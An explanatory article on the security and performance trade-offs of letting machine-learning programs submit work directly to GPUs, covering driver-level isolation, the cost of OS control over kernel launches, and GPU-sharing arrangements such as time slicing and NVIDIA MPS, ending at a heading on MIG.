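# Security costs of running machine learning directly on accelerators with little operating-system protection

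## What does an operating system protect, and how does a program reach the GPU?

Most of the arithmetic in machine learning runs on accelerators, which are chips for bulk arithmetic that work alongside a computer's main processor, the CPU. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Programs on the CPU run under an operating system, which isolates them from one another and checks their requests for memory, files and devices. Work sent to the GPU largely bypasses those checks. A program writes its commands into memory that the GPU reads, signals the GPU and collects the result, usually without involving the operating system.

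This is a form of kernel bypass, in which a program gives work to a device without going through the operating system for each request. Vendors chose it for speed, but it leaves much of the job of isolating users from each other to drivers, firmware and chips that fewer outsiders have examined. Researchers have since used shared GPUs to read other users' data, corrupt models and break into the host machines.

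The word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings in this field. The OS kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and isolates programs from each other. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices.

### What the OS kernel does for a CPU program

The OS kernel has full access to the machine. Everything else runs as a process, which the textbook chapter *The Kernel Abstraction* defines as a program executing with restricted rights. The CPU enforces the restriction by running the kernel in a privileged mode and everything else in user mode, where it blocks any instruction that would let a process expand its own rights.

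An operating system keeps processes out of each other's memory. Each process uses its own set of addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations through a page table. The page table also records what the process may access, and only the OS kernel can change it. A process therefore has no address that leads to another's memory unless the kernel has arranged for them to share some. If a process tries a forbidden address, the CPU hands control to the kernel, which usually halts the process. Page tables also protect devices. Software controls a disk or a network card by reading and writing special memory addresses, and the kernel can leave these out of a program's page table so that the program can't reach the disk without passing the file-permission check.

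According to *mmap(2)*, the Linux manual page for the system call that maps memory, Linux also fills new memory with zeros before a program can read it, so nothing from the memory's previous owner remains. An option skips this clearing for speed, but because of the security implications, system builders normally enable it only on embedded devices, where one party controls everything in memory.

To use anything outside its own memory, a process makes a system call, which is a request that the OS kernel checks before acting on it. *Mechanism*, another textbook chapter (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), gives the example of a program that asks to write out the contents of a buffer but supplies an address in the kernel's own memory. If the kernel failed to reject that address, the program could read the memory of every other process on the machine.

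The OS kernel can also take the processor away from a running program. A hardware timer interrupts the program every few milliseconds, and the kernel then decides which program runs next. Apple's MacOS lacked this ability until 2002, so a program stuck in an endless loop could force the user to reboot. The kernel also records each process's location in memory, the user who started it and its privileges. Administrators and security tools can use these records to see who is using the machine and for what.

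CPU programs also run directly on the hardware, without the OS kernel inspecting each instruction. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau call this scheme "limited direct execution". It is limited because the hardware checks every memory access, and because system calls and the timer keep returning control to the OS kernel. These limits are what matter for a comparison with GPUs.

### The parts of a GPU

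A GPU consists of many compute units (NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors), each with an array of simple cores. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) reports 84 compute units for a large AMD desktop card, the Radeon RX 7900 XT, and 8 for a Qualcomm phone chip. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has 188.

Two kinds of GPU memory matter most for security. Global memory is the large main memory, 96 GB on the NVIDIA card. It holds model weights and data, and all compute units can reach it. Local memory is a small, fast store inside each compute unit, typically 16 to 64 KB. It is called "shared memory" in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The Radeon card has about 5 MB of local memory in total.

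A GPU kernel runs as many threads, all executing the same code on different pieces of data. The threads are divided into groups. Each group runs on a single compute unit, and only threads in the same group share local memory. In a matrix multiplication, a group typically computes one tile of the output. It first copies the matching pieces of the two inputs from global to local memory, because it uses each value many times. A neural network runs as a long sequence of GPU kernels, often one or more for each layer.

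The GPU also translates addresses through page tables, which are maintained by the driver, the vendor's software that sets up and controls the device. NVIDIA's driver consists of a library that runs inside the user's program with no special rights and a privileged part that runs inside the OS kernel. The privileged part creates channels, each of which is a command queue together with the state the GPU needs to run it. *VUDA* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced how each channel's record in GPU memory leads to a particular page table. Two programs can therefore use the same GPU with separate address spaces, much as they do on the CPU.

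### One matrix multiplication from start to finish

A Python program might hold two matrices in main memory and use PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to multiply them on an NVIDIA GPU under Linux. *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) lists the usual steps of such a task in order: allocate GPU memory, copy the inputs over, launch GPU kernels, and copy the results back. Some preparation comes before these steps. The table marks where the OS kernel, including the part of the driver inside it, is involved.

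| Step | What carries it out | Does the OS kernel check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the GPU's device file | OS kernel | Yes |
| Create a context, with page tables and channels | Driver, privileged part | Yes |
| Map GPU memory and control registers | Driver, privileged part | Yes |
| Write copy and launch commands to the queue | Driver library in the program | No |
| Signal the GPU | Driver library in the program | No |
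| Run the GPU kernel | GPU | No |
| Report completion | GPU | No |

Linux presents the GPU to programs as a file, and the OS kernel checks whether the user may open it. The driver library then uses system calls to request memory and a context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, from the privileged part of the driver. One of these calls maps the GPU's "doorbell", a control register for announcing new work, into the program's own address space. An operating system ordinarily doesn't give programs direct access to this kind of address.

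From then on the program can send commands to the GPU without help. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traced this path on an NVIDIA A40. When PyTorch copies the matrices to the GPU, the driver library translates the copy into GPU commands. For inputs below 24 KiB, about the size of a 78-by-78 matrix of 32-bit numbers, the library put the data among the commands. For larger inputs it wrote only the addresses and the size, and a copy engine on the GPU fetched the data from main memory. This is direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU handling the data. Many machines restrict DMA with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device may reach.

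The multiplication follows the same route. PyTorch selects a suitable GPU kernel, and the driver library writes commands that identify the kernel's code, the number of threads and the addresses of the matrices. A hardware manual from NVIDIA breaks the submission into four steps:

1. Write the commands into a buffer.
2. Add an entry to the queue that points to the buffer.
3. Advance the index that marks the newest entry.
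4. Write the channel's number to the doorbell.

Each step is an ordinary write to memory, and the CPU stays in user mode throughout. The Python program can do other work while the commands wait in the queue.

The GPU reads the queue entry, fetches the commands and distributes the groups of threads across its compute units. The final command makes the GPU write an agreed value to an agreed memory address. The commands run in order, so when that value appears, all the earlier commands have finished. The program waits for the value, then copies the product back to main memory through the same queue. If it then multiplies another pair of matrices, it can reuse the context, the channel and often the memory, so the second multiplication may run without any check by the OS kernel.

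Little of a program's communication with the GPU normally passes through the OS kernel, so Yan and colleagues modified the privileged part of the driver to observe it. The modified driver gave programs a page of ordinary memory in place of the real doorbell. The researchers set the CPU's debugging registers to stop the program whenever it wrote to that page, so that they could read the waiting commands before passing the signal on to the GPU. Counting signals would have been a poor substitute for reading the commands, because one signal can submit many operations. Using a CUDA feature that bundles operations into a single launch, CUDA 13.0 submitted a chain of 2,000 GPU kernels with one write to the doorbell.

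On AMD GPUs before the GFX11 generation, by contrast, the main graphics driver keeps the queue in the OS kernel's memory, and each submission passes through the driver, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Ring Buffer*. Newer AMD chips also offer queues in user space, which AMD's separate compute driver was already using. Passing submissions through the driver adds limited protection, because the user's program generates the commands in both designs. The driver can count, delay or refuse a submission, but it has no practical way to judge what a GPU kernel will do once it runs.

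### Protection set up in advance

The OS kernel and the driver set up protection for GPU work before the work starts. After that, the driver, the firmware (software that runs on the device itself) and the GPU hardware have to enforce that protection.

AMD's user-space queues are the best-documented case. When a program creates a queue, it supplies the memory addresses and doorbell for that queue. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues*, the privileged driver must validate these and return an error if they are invalid. Once the queue exists, the program can submit any work to it, and firmware schedules when each queue runs. The driver can still pause the queues, move data to another place in memory, update the page tables and then let the queues resume.

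Of the CPU's protections, separate address spaces carry over best to the GPU and matter most there. Yan and colleagues bypassed the CUDA software and wrote their own copy commands straight into the queue, and the GPU executed them. A hostile program can therefore skip any check in the driver library, but the GPU's page tables stop it from accessing another program's memory. The queue itself also has smaller safeguards. According to NVIDIA's manual, the hardware ignores a signal for a channel that does not exist. NVIDIA's driver source, in a copy that DragonFly BSD hosts, includes a rule against putting queue-control data from different isolation domains, such as a guest's user process and its OS kernel, on the same physical page, because a page is the smallest unit that an operating system can isolate.

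Whether memory is cleared depends more on the vendor and the settings. AMD's driver, for instance, can wipe local memory and registers between jobs, but *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes this as a feature to enable. Enabling it also makes processes take turns on the GPU.

Sources disagree about how programs share a GPU's processor time. Sorensen and Khlaaf write that GPUs generally finish one GPU kernel before starting the next, even when the two belong to different users. Xu and colleagues give a more recent and better account of NVIDIA's hardware, in which the driver places channels in groups and a scheduler on the GPU gives the groups time slices in rotation. Neither arrangement gives ordinary software the control that an OS kernel has over a CPU. Nourai and Bastani (2026), in *The GPU Needs an Operating System*, found that raising the priority of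 urgent work did not interrupt work already in progress. On an AMD MI300X, an urgent job waited 180 milliseconds behind a 200-millisecond background job. Their concern is idle hardware and slow replies, not security, but the same lack of control would let a hostile program delay other programs.

Direct access to the GPU weakens the operating system's record of activity more than its other protections. The OS kernel records which process opened the GPU and how much memory it mapped, but little about what ran there. According to AMD's documentation, the driver will usually notice a stuck user queue only when it tries to pause the queue for another reason. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) notes that security tools on the CPU cannot follow a program after it launches on the GPU. It cites a cryptocurrency miner, hidden in the software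 of a video-game service, that ran on players' GPUs without their knowledge. *gpu_ext* (2025) tries to remedy the problem by adding programmable control points to the GPU driver, on the grounds that management software in user space lacks a view across applications.

Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) wrote in *CUDA Leaks* that for data on the GPU, "the driver takes the place of the Operating System". They worried that experts thoroughly review the isolation in operating systems but had not done the same for GPU drivers, whose source code was secret. NVIDIA published the source code of its privileged driver in 2022, but the library that produces the commands remains closed.

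### Three possible attackers

Whether these protections suffice depends on the attacker. The most obvious attacker is another user of the same GPU, who needs only permission to run GPU programs. An ordinary account on a shared workstation or an app on a phone may already have that permission. The attacker and victim don't have to use the GPU at the same time. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) considers a cloud customer who rents a machine just after the victim has given it up. The GPU stays powered between the two rentals, so its memory can keep the victim's data.

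A customer may also attack the provider. Cloud companies confine their tenants, the customers whose work runs on hardware that may also serve others, mainly with containers or virtual machines. A container is a set of programs that the provider's OS kernel runs but separates from the rest of the machine. A privileged driver in that kernel handles the tenant's requests for GPU memory and channels, and a single mistake there can expose the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own OS kernel and shares the physical machine with others through software called a hypervisor. If a virtual machine has its own GPU, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, but the GPU is still a device in the provider's computer that can read and write memory by DMA.

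The last attacker is the provider, or anyone who has taken over the provider's systems. The protections described so far don't work against this attacker, who controls the software that sets them up. For example, by changing the driver on their own machine, Yan and colleagues could read the full stream of commands that an unmodified program sent to the GPU. A customer who wants to keep a model or its data from the operator needs protection based in the hardware, which confidential computing aims to provide.

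## How much speed does bypassing the operating system buy?

For large language models, bypassing the operating system probably saves a few percent of running time, and less than one percent when the software submits GPU work in large batches. Programs that send the GPU many small jobs save much more. In a 2014 experiment, some such programs ran 30 to 40 percent slower when the operating system kernel handled every request.

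An operating system that controlled GPU work would add two main delays. Entering the OS kernel takes a microsecond or two, but a program might do it hundreds of times for each word a language model generates. Interrupting the GPU to give another program a turn takes about 200 microseconds, but happens less often. Clearing memory between users also takes time, though the time needed doesn't depend on the number of requests.

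### Entering the OS kernel

Menychtas, Shen and Scott (2014), in *Disengaged Scheduling for Fair, Protected Access to Fast Computational Accelerators*, compared submitting GPU requests directly with submitting them through the OS kernel. On their machine, which had an NVIDIA GTX 670, writing a request straight to the GPU took 305 CPU cycles, or about 0.13 microseconds. They report that entering the OS kernel and returning can take thousands of cycles. On their 2.27 GHz processor, 2,300 to 4,500 cycles is roughly 1 to 2 microseconds. Part of this delay comes after the return, because the OS kernel's work pushes the program's data out of the CPU's caches.

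Saving a microsecond matters only if the GPU job is short. For requests that kept the GPU busy for 10 to 100 microseconds, Menychtas and colleagues found that direct access gave 8 to 35 percent more throughput than a driver that entered the OS kernel for each request. The gain was 48 to 170 percent when that driver also did substantial processing each time it entered the kernel. However, they measured direct access on an NVIDIA GPU and access through the kernel on an AMD one, so differences between the GPUs and their drivers may account for part of the gain.

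Launching a GPU kernel takes much longer than the final write to the GPU. *TaxBreak* (2026) divides the launch time into the work of the machine-learning framework, the work of the vendor's libraries, and a minimum that remains even for an empty GPU kernel. Ordinary user-space software does the first two, and it has to run whether or not the OS kernel is involved.

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how much GPU kernel launches delay a language model serving a single user. On an NVIDIA H100, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B took 14.83 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word) when the CPU launched each kernel separately. Recording the whole sequence of launches and replaying it as a unit cut this to 11.78 milliseconds. Assuming 320 launches per token, this saves about 9.5 microseconds per launch. An extra 1 to 2 microseconds per launch in the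 OS kernel would be small by comparison.

On the much slower L4, the same change made the model only 2.8 percent faster. Each GPU kernel takes longer there, so the CPU can prepare the next launch before the current kernel finishes. A short call into the OS kernel would mostly overlap with that GPU work too, adding little delay. Launch overhead therefore matters more as GPUs get faster.

### An example: generating one token

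A language model reruns its sequence of GPU kernels for every token. If each token needs n kernel launches and OS control delays each launch by t, the added time per token is n × t, provided none of the delay overlaps with GPU work.

A 32-layer model with ten launches per layer makes 320 launches per token. If each launch takes 1 to 2 microseconds and each token takes 10 milliseconds, control adds 320 to 640 microseconds per token, or 3.2 to 6.4 percent. The number of launches is illustrative, but the time per token is close to Chen's results on the H100, and the time per launch fits the cycle counts above.

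Most serving software now uses CUDA graphs instead of launching every GPU kernel separately. *CoRun* (2026) describes a CUDA graph as a recording of many GPU kernels and their dependencies that the CPU can replay with one launch. *Foundry* (2026) calls CUDA graphs the de facto way to speed up language models, because generating text involves many short GPU kernels.

Some separate launches remain in practice. In *Berth*, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) counted about 42 separate launches per step in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, even with CUDA graphs fully enabled. Each step adds one token to every active request. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports a similar ratio from one recording, about 34 launches for each run of the main graph.

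| How the CPU submits the work | Launches per token | Time added by OS control | Share of 10 ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each GPU kernel separately | 320 (assumed) | 320–640 µs | 3.2–6.4% |
| CUDA graphs in vLLM | About 42 (measured) | 42–84 µs | 0.4–0.8% |
| One graph for the whole token | 1 (ideal case) | 1–2 µs | 0.01–0.02% |

These figures assume one simple check per launch. If the OS kernel examined every command inside a graph, the overhead would again grow with the number of GPU kernels.

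A recorded CUDA graph is valid only while the operations, memory addresses and launch settings stay the same. Serving software therefore records graphs for a set of sizes and pads smaller jobs to fit, for example by adding one dummy token to a batch of 31 so that it can use the graph for 32. Prompts vary too much in length for this, so the software commonly launches their GPU kernels one at a time. These kernels tend to run longer. *LithOS* (Coppock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found kernels lasting several milliseconds when language models processed long prompts. A 2-microsecond check would add only 0.2 percent to a 1-millisecond kernel.

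Batching also gives software fewer chances to control what the GPU runs. In one of Khodabandehlou and colleagues' tests, a training job submitted 934 GPU kernels as a single graph that ran for 382 milliseconds. Software that acts only when work is submitted cannot intervene until such a graph finishes, so running another program sooner requires interrupting the GPU.

### Interrupting the GPU

A GPU is slow to interrupt because it has to save the state of many thousands of threads before it can run another program. Khodabandehlou and colleagues measured the delay on an NVIDIA A100. One process kept the GPU busy with matrix multiplications of 61 milliseconds each, while another launched a tiny GPU kernel at random intervals. This kernel took 54 microseconds to launch and finish on an idle GPU, and typically 270 microseconds on the busy one. The researchers attribute about 200 of those 270 microseconds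 to the switch between processes, which is at least 100 times as long as entering the OS kernel takes.

The worst delay was 2.26 milliseconds, because the GPU's scheduler lets a process finish any time slice it has started, and a slice lasts about 2 milliseconds. The interruptions reduced the long-running job's throughput by only 1.2 percent. In a busier test with several programs, switching took 2 to 4 percent of the GPU's time. Each program also ran slightly slower after a switch because it had to refill the GPU's caches.

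The A100 measurements show that the hardware interrupts GPU kernels to switch between processes, but users have no documented way to specify when it should do so or whose work is urgent. Researchers describe this ability in conflicting ways. *Hummingbird* (2026) reports that most closed-source GPUs, NVIDIA's in particular, do not let users interrupt a GPU kernel after submission, while Coppock and colleagues write of a "lack of hardware preemption".

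The GPU's scheduler gives every process equal turns, which can make urgent work miss its deadline. Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested an image-recognition service with a 15-millisecond deadline. The service met the deadline for 97.3 percent of requests when it had the GPU to itself and for 64.9 percent when it took turns with a training job.

### Intervening only occasionally

In 2014, there was no documented way to interrupt a GPU. The GTX 670 appeared to take one request from each program in turn, so a program with longer requests got more of the GPU. One image-compression routine ran more than 10 times slower alongside such a program than it did alone. Menychtas and colleagues wrote that existing systems offered "at most two of protection, efficiency, and fairness".

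The first solution put the OS kernel in charge of every request. It removed the GPU's doorbell, the register that announces new work, from the program's page table. When the program tried to write to the doorbell, the CPU stopped it and handed control to the kernel. The kernel noted the request, checked whether it was the program's turn, and either delayed the program or let the write through. Unlike a replacement library, this worked even against a program that tried to avoid control.

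Programs with large requests barely slowed down, but three with smaller ones ran 30, 38 and 40 percent slower. The 40 percent slowdown was in a route-finding program whose requests averaged 141 microseconds. Its published timings imply that OS control added at least 56 microseconds per request. That is far more than entering the OS kernel takes, because the kernel also had to search the program's buffers, track each request and check regularly for its completion. At 56 microseconds each, 320 launches would add about 18 milliseconds to a token that otherwise takes 10 milliseconds.

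The researchers then let programs use the GPU directly most of the time, an approach they called disengaged scheduling. In the simpler version, programs take turns of 30 milliseconds. During its turn, a program writes to the doorbell freely while the OS kernel blocks the others. At the end of the turn, the OS kernel waits for unfinished requests to complete and deducts any overrun from that program's later turns. This added no more than about 2 percent to the running time of a program running alone, but it left the GPU idle whenever the current program had no work for it.

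A more flexible version let several programs use the GPU together. It repeated four steps:

1. Block new requests and wait for the GPU to finish its current work.
2. Give each active program the GPU to itself for up to 5 milliseconds, and measure its requests.
3. Estimate how much GPU time each program has used, and block those that are well ahead.
4. Let the others submit work directly for several times as long as the measurements took.

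A program running alone took at most 5 percent longer with this version. When programs ran together, overall efficiency was 4 percent lower on average than with direct access, and 18 percent lower in the worst case. Two programs sharing the GPU usually each ran at about half speed, which is a fair split. The researchers deliberately chose programs with small requests, so large machine-learning jobs would probably lose less.

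The prototype wasn't secure against a determined attacker. The OS kernel checked whether a request had finished by reading a counter in memory that the program could also access, and the researchers acknowledged that a malicious program might falsify it. If a request ran for too long, the kernel could only kill the program that had sent it. The method also controls only GPU time and relies on the GPU's own page tables to keep programs out of each other's memory.

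The OS can enforce some limits without controlling individual requests. On the GTX 670, a program that created 48 contexts used up all the available command queues, and no other program could use the GPU. Menychtas and colleagues proposed capping the number of queues per program. The OS kernel already helps create each queue, so enforcing a cap would not slow down launches.

### Operating systems for GPUs

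Researchers have tried to bring GPUs under an operating system's control since at least 2011. PTask (2011) supplied a replacement library that made a system call for each GPU request. TimeGraph (2011) and Gdev (2012) replaced NVIDIA's software with open-source drivers that could report every request to the OS kernel. Menychtas and colleagues objected that both approaches slow down small requests. They added that a replacement library protects against hostile programs only if the system also blocks the vendor's direct route to the GPU.

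Coppock and colleagues revived the idea with LithOS, which they call a first step towards an operating system for GPUs. LithOS runs in user space, where its library replaces NVIDIA's, holds GPU kernel launches in its own queues and controls when they reach the GPU. It also splits long GPU kernels into smaller pieces so that an urgent job doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish.

LithOS was tested on an A100 GPU running urgent language and vision services beside training jobs. Compared with running alone, the slowest one percent of urgent requests took at most about 20 percent longer with LithOS and nearly six times as long with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which runs several programs on the GPU at once. Splitting GPU kernels reduced throughput by 10 percent. A separate feature gave each kernel only as many compute units as it could use well, which freed about a quarter of the GPU's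 capacity and reduced speed by 4 percent.

The researchers argue mainly that better management can recover more GPU time than it uses. They found that GPUs in an advertising service at Meta were busy only 27 percent of the time on average. If an operating system let a second program use much of the idle time, a 10 percent overhead would be easy to accept.

Khodabandehlou and colleagues' system, Berth, takes less work to install because it leaves the driver and applications unchanged. A small library holds back a background job's launches whenever an urgent service needs the GPU, and the GPU's own scheduler interrupts whatever is still running. Across 31 test scenarios, urgent services met their deadlines for 95.8 percent of requests, compared with 97.9 percent when each ran alone. Background jobs kept 48 percent of their normal speed. With ordinary time slicing, they kept 51 percent, but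 urgent services met their deadlines only about half the time.

These results are good evidence that software can manage GPU time with little overhead, but weaker evidence that it can protect users from each other. LithOS and Berth both work through libraries loaded into the user's program, which a hostile program could bypass by writing directly to the GPU's queue. Berth also shortens the background job's time slice through a call that NVIDIA's driver accepts from unprivileged programs, so a hostile job could presumably undo the change. Berth is designed for systems where one operator starts every program.

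*gpu_ext* puts control in the privileged part of NVIDIA's driver, where a program can't simply skip it. Administrators can attach small policies that run when a program creates a queue or needs data moved into GPU memory. A policy can refuse a new queue or set its priority and time slice, and later launches still go directly to the GPU. On an RTX 5090, adding the places where policies attach slowed two test programs by less than 0.2 percent when no policy was attached. In a test with six competing processes, a scheduling policy cut the longest launch delays of the urgent processes by 95 percent without slowing the others.

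Monitoring activity on the GPU slows programs more than controlling access to it, because the monitoring code has to run on the GPU too. Three of *gpu_ext*'s monitoring tools slowed a language model by 3 to 14 percent on an older Tesla P40. An existing NVIDIA tool for the same purpose slowed it by 85 percent or more. An operating system could therefore control who uses a GPU with almost no loss of speed, but keeping a detailed record of what they do with it would slow their programs noticeably.

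### Causes other than speed

If occasional control by the operating system slows accelerators so little, speed alone can't explain why it has so little control over them. Much of the remaining explanation is historical. GPUs began as graphics devices, and a desktop graphics card usually served one person. According to Sorensen and Khlaaf, performance was critical in that setting, while security flaws seldom had serious consequences.

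Menychtas and colleagues observed that operating systems treated accelerators, including GPUs, as simple devices with predictable response times. That works for a disk, which reads a block and is then free for the next request. But a GPU runs whole programs, which can contain endless loops.

Vendors also redesigned their GPUs often. Sorensen and Khlaaf link the frequent changes in hardware and programming methods to complicated software and vague specifications. CPU makers publish volumes of documentation on their instruction sets, but NVIDIA provided only a few short tables. Mittal and colleagues say that the division of work between GPU hardware and software was unclear and changed between generations. An operating system built around one generation's behaviour might have failed on the next.

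Mittal and colleagues argue that the lack of official documentation let vendors alter a design for speed even when that weakened security, and that the little vendors did publish covered only performance. This secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to add protection. The University of Rochester's *First-Class Operating System Management of Computational Accelerators* lists a 2013 paper devoted to inferring how NVIDIA's closed software communicates with the GPU. Menychtas and colleagues needed that work before they could build their scheduler. They wrote that a production version would require vendors to document how the GPU queues requests and reports their completion, but that vendors could keep most of the contents of each request secret.

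## When do different users share a GPU, and what separates them?

Cloud companies and research institutions put several users on one GPU because a single job often leaves most of it idle. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) recorded the activity of 319 NVIDIA A100s on a university cluster ten times a second for ten days in autumn 2024. Jobs used 29 percent of the cluster's compute capacity and 16 percent of its GPU memory, and half of the jobs averaged less than 5 percent of the compute capacity they had reserved. Users still had to queue, with a median wait of nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and about two days for jobs that needed several.

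NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool does not show much of this idleness, because it reports the share of time that the GPU is running anything. An A100 has 108 compute units, and a job that keeps only one busy can register as 100 percent use.

Commercial GPUs are also underused. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed six months of records from 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba. In services that answer users live, median compute use was 6 percent. Generative models such as chatbots filled 94 percent of GPU memory but used 5 percent of compute capacity. Older kinds of neural network used 20 percent of memory and 6 percent of compute. A GPU running one chatbot would therefore rarely have enough memory for a second, though it might have room for a small model of an older kind.

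Alibaba's departments rarely run two jobs on one GPU at the same time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the memory needs of generative models and the weak isolation between jobs, which lets them slow each other down. The company instead lends whole idle GPUs to low-priority jobs and evicts those jobs when the owner wants the GPU back, which takes 13 seconds on average. This raised the share of GPUs in use by a job from 68 to 93 percent. These users all work for one company, but a public cloud that did the same would pass each GPU between strangers and would have to clear the GPU's memory every time.

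### The arrangements compared

The table lists several ways providers can share GPUs, roughly from the least separation between users to the most. In the first, one program serves many users. The next three let separate programs use the same GPU. Time slicing gives them turns, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs them at the same time, and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into hardware partitions. Google Cloud offers customers all three (*About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*). The remaining methods give each customer a virtual machine or a whole server.

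| Arrangement | Memory addresses | Memory capacity | Caches and memory bandwidth | Compute units | If one program crashes | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program for all users | Common | Common | Common | Common | All users lose service | Very little |
| Time slicing | Separate | Common | Common | In turns | Others usually continue | Switching; idle units during each turn |
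| MPS | Separate since 2017 | Common, with optional limits | Common | Common, with optional limits | Others often crash too | Some memory per program |
| MIG | Separate | Fixed share | Fixed share | Fixed share | Other partitions continue | Capacity that fits no partition |
| Virtual GPU, time-sliced | Separate | Fixed share | Common | In turns | Others should continue | Switching; unused memory |
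| Whole GPU for one virtual machine | Separate | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Other customers continue | Everything the customer leaves idle |
| Whole server for one customer | Separate | All GPUs | All GPUs | All GPUs | Other customers continue | Idle GPUs, processors and memory |

### Many users in one program

Chatbots and similar services are probably the most common way for strangers to share a GPU. The provider runs one program that holds a single copy of the model and processes many users' requests together. Sharing one copy saves memory. A model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so separate copies for ten customers would need 140 GB. Processing requests together also saves time, because the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, and one read can serve the whole batch.

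No hardware boundary separates these users. A program can submit work through several independent queues, called streams. NVIDIA's *Concepts* describes streams as sharing addresses, compute units, caches and memory, and an error in one affects the whole process. The serving software has to track which data belongs to which user, including each request's KV cache, the intermediate results stored so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. A tracking mistake could put one user's text into another user's answer.

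Users also pose less danger here than in the other arrangements. They send text or images, not GPU code, so they can't try out memory addresses. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the serving software or learn something from how quickly it responds.

### Time slicing

With time slicing, the GPU runs one program at a time, and each program has its own context and page tables. Switching between programs took only 2 to 4 percent of the GPU's time in the A100 tests described earlier. More capacity is lost when a small job leaves most of the compute units idle during its turn, because no other program can use them.

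Vendors promise little isolation between programs that share a GPU by time-slicing. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for a widely used container-management system, warns of "no memory or fault-isolation" between the programs. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also says there is no memory or compute isolation. Yet elsewhere NVIDIA lists a separate address space and fault isolation among the properties of every GPU context. *Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) also states that a program in one context cannot access the memory of a program in another.

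The warnings about memory probably concern how much of it each program can use. Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* explains that all programs share the same GPU memory, so heavy use by one can affect the rest. A program that uses too much memory can leave the others with too little to run, but it has no address that leads to their data. The two accounts of faults are harder to reconcile. A provider would be unwise to promise customers that one program's crash will never affect another, because NVIDIA's own guide for containers does not guarantee this.

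### MPS and crashes

MPS places all the programs' command queues in a single shared context, so one program can use the compute units that another leaves free. On GPUs from the Volta generation (2017) onward, each program has a fully isolated address space, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. An earlier edition explains that on older GPUs, a GPU kernel that wrote outside its own memory could change another program's data without causing an error. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) still describes MPS as lacking address-space isolation, but this is true only of the older GPUs.

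By default, MPS serves one operating-system user at a time, and other users' programs wait. An administrator can let several users share it at once, but NVIDIA describes this as "dropping isolation between users". MPS therefore suits a single customer running many small programs much better than a group of customers who each run one.

The shared context also means that one program's error can stop the others. When a program causes a fatal fault on the GPU, MPS reports the fault to every program on that GPU, and all of them must exit before MPS accepts new work. The damage can spread to a second GPU if some program uses both. NVIDIA gives an example with four programs:

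- A runs on GPU 0.
- B runs on GPUs 0 and 1.
- C runs on GPU 1.
- D runs on GPU 2.

If A causes a fatal fault, B and C must also exit, although C never shared a GPU with A, and only D continues. Even pressing Ctrl-C to stop a program with unfinished GPU work can make other programs hang or corrupt their results.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, tested whether errors in one program crash another running beside it on the same GPU. Seven of the nine kinds of invalid memory access they deliberately caused did so, as did all five kinds of execution error, such as an illegal instruction. An ordinary bug can cause these errors, and a customer can also trigger them deliberately to shut down a competitor's service.

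The researchers could fix the memory errors because NVIDIA has published the relevant part of its driver. Their modified driver redirects the invalid access to a dummy page, suspends the faulty program and then ends it. In their test, a language model running alongside continued with no visible loss of speed. The execution errors were harder to fix because closed firmware on the GPU handles them, so the researchers kept a standby copy of the service, which took over after 355 milliseconds and needed about 600 MB of extra GPU memory.

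NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* describes a partial remedy that the company has since added. From driver version r610, an administrator can reserve compute units for particular programs. The driver can then identify which program caused an execution error and stop only that one. However, other programs can no longer use the reserved units when those units are idle, which removes much of the reason for using MPS.

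Without such reservations, MPS sets only upper limits. A program with a limit of 50 percent may use up to half of the compute units, but MPS does not reserve that half for it. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes two memory limits in the latest version. MPS refuses any request above the hard limit, and if memory runs short, it may evict a program that has passed the lower, soft limit. MPS also makes activity records less useful, because monitoring tools attribute every program's work to the MPS server.

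*Guardian* is designed to keep the speed of MPS without letting one program's crash bring down the others. Programs cannot access the GPU directly. They send their requests to a manager, which submits the work for them. All programs share one address space, but each has its own region. *Guardian* rewrites their GPU kernels in advance, adding two instructions to each memory access. These force the address into the program's own region. On machine-learning programs, Pavlidakis and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 9 percent compared with unmodified programs and about 5 percent compared with MPS. Programs sharing a GPU finished in 37 percent less time than with time slicing. For 16 programs, *Guardian* used 176 MB of memory, while MPS used 2.8 GB. *Guardian* is not designed to prevent timing leaks or stop one program from monopolizing the GPU, and it leaves some less common types of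 GPU memory unprotected.

### MIG and the price of fixed sizes

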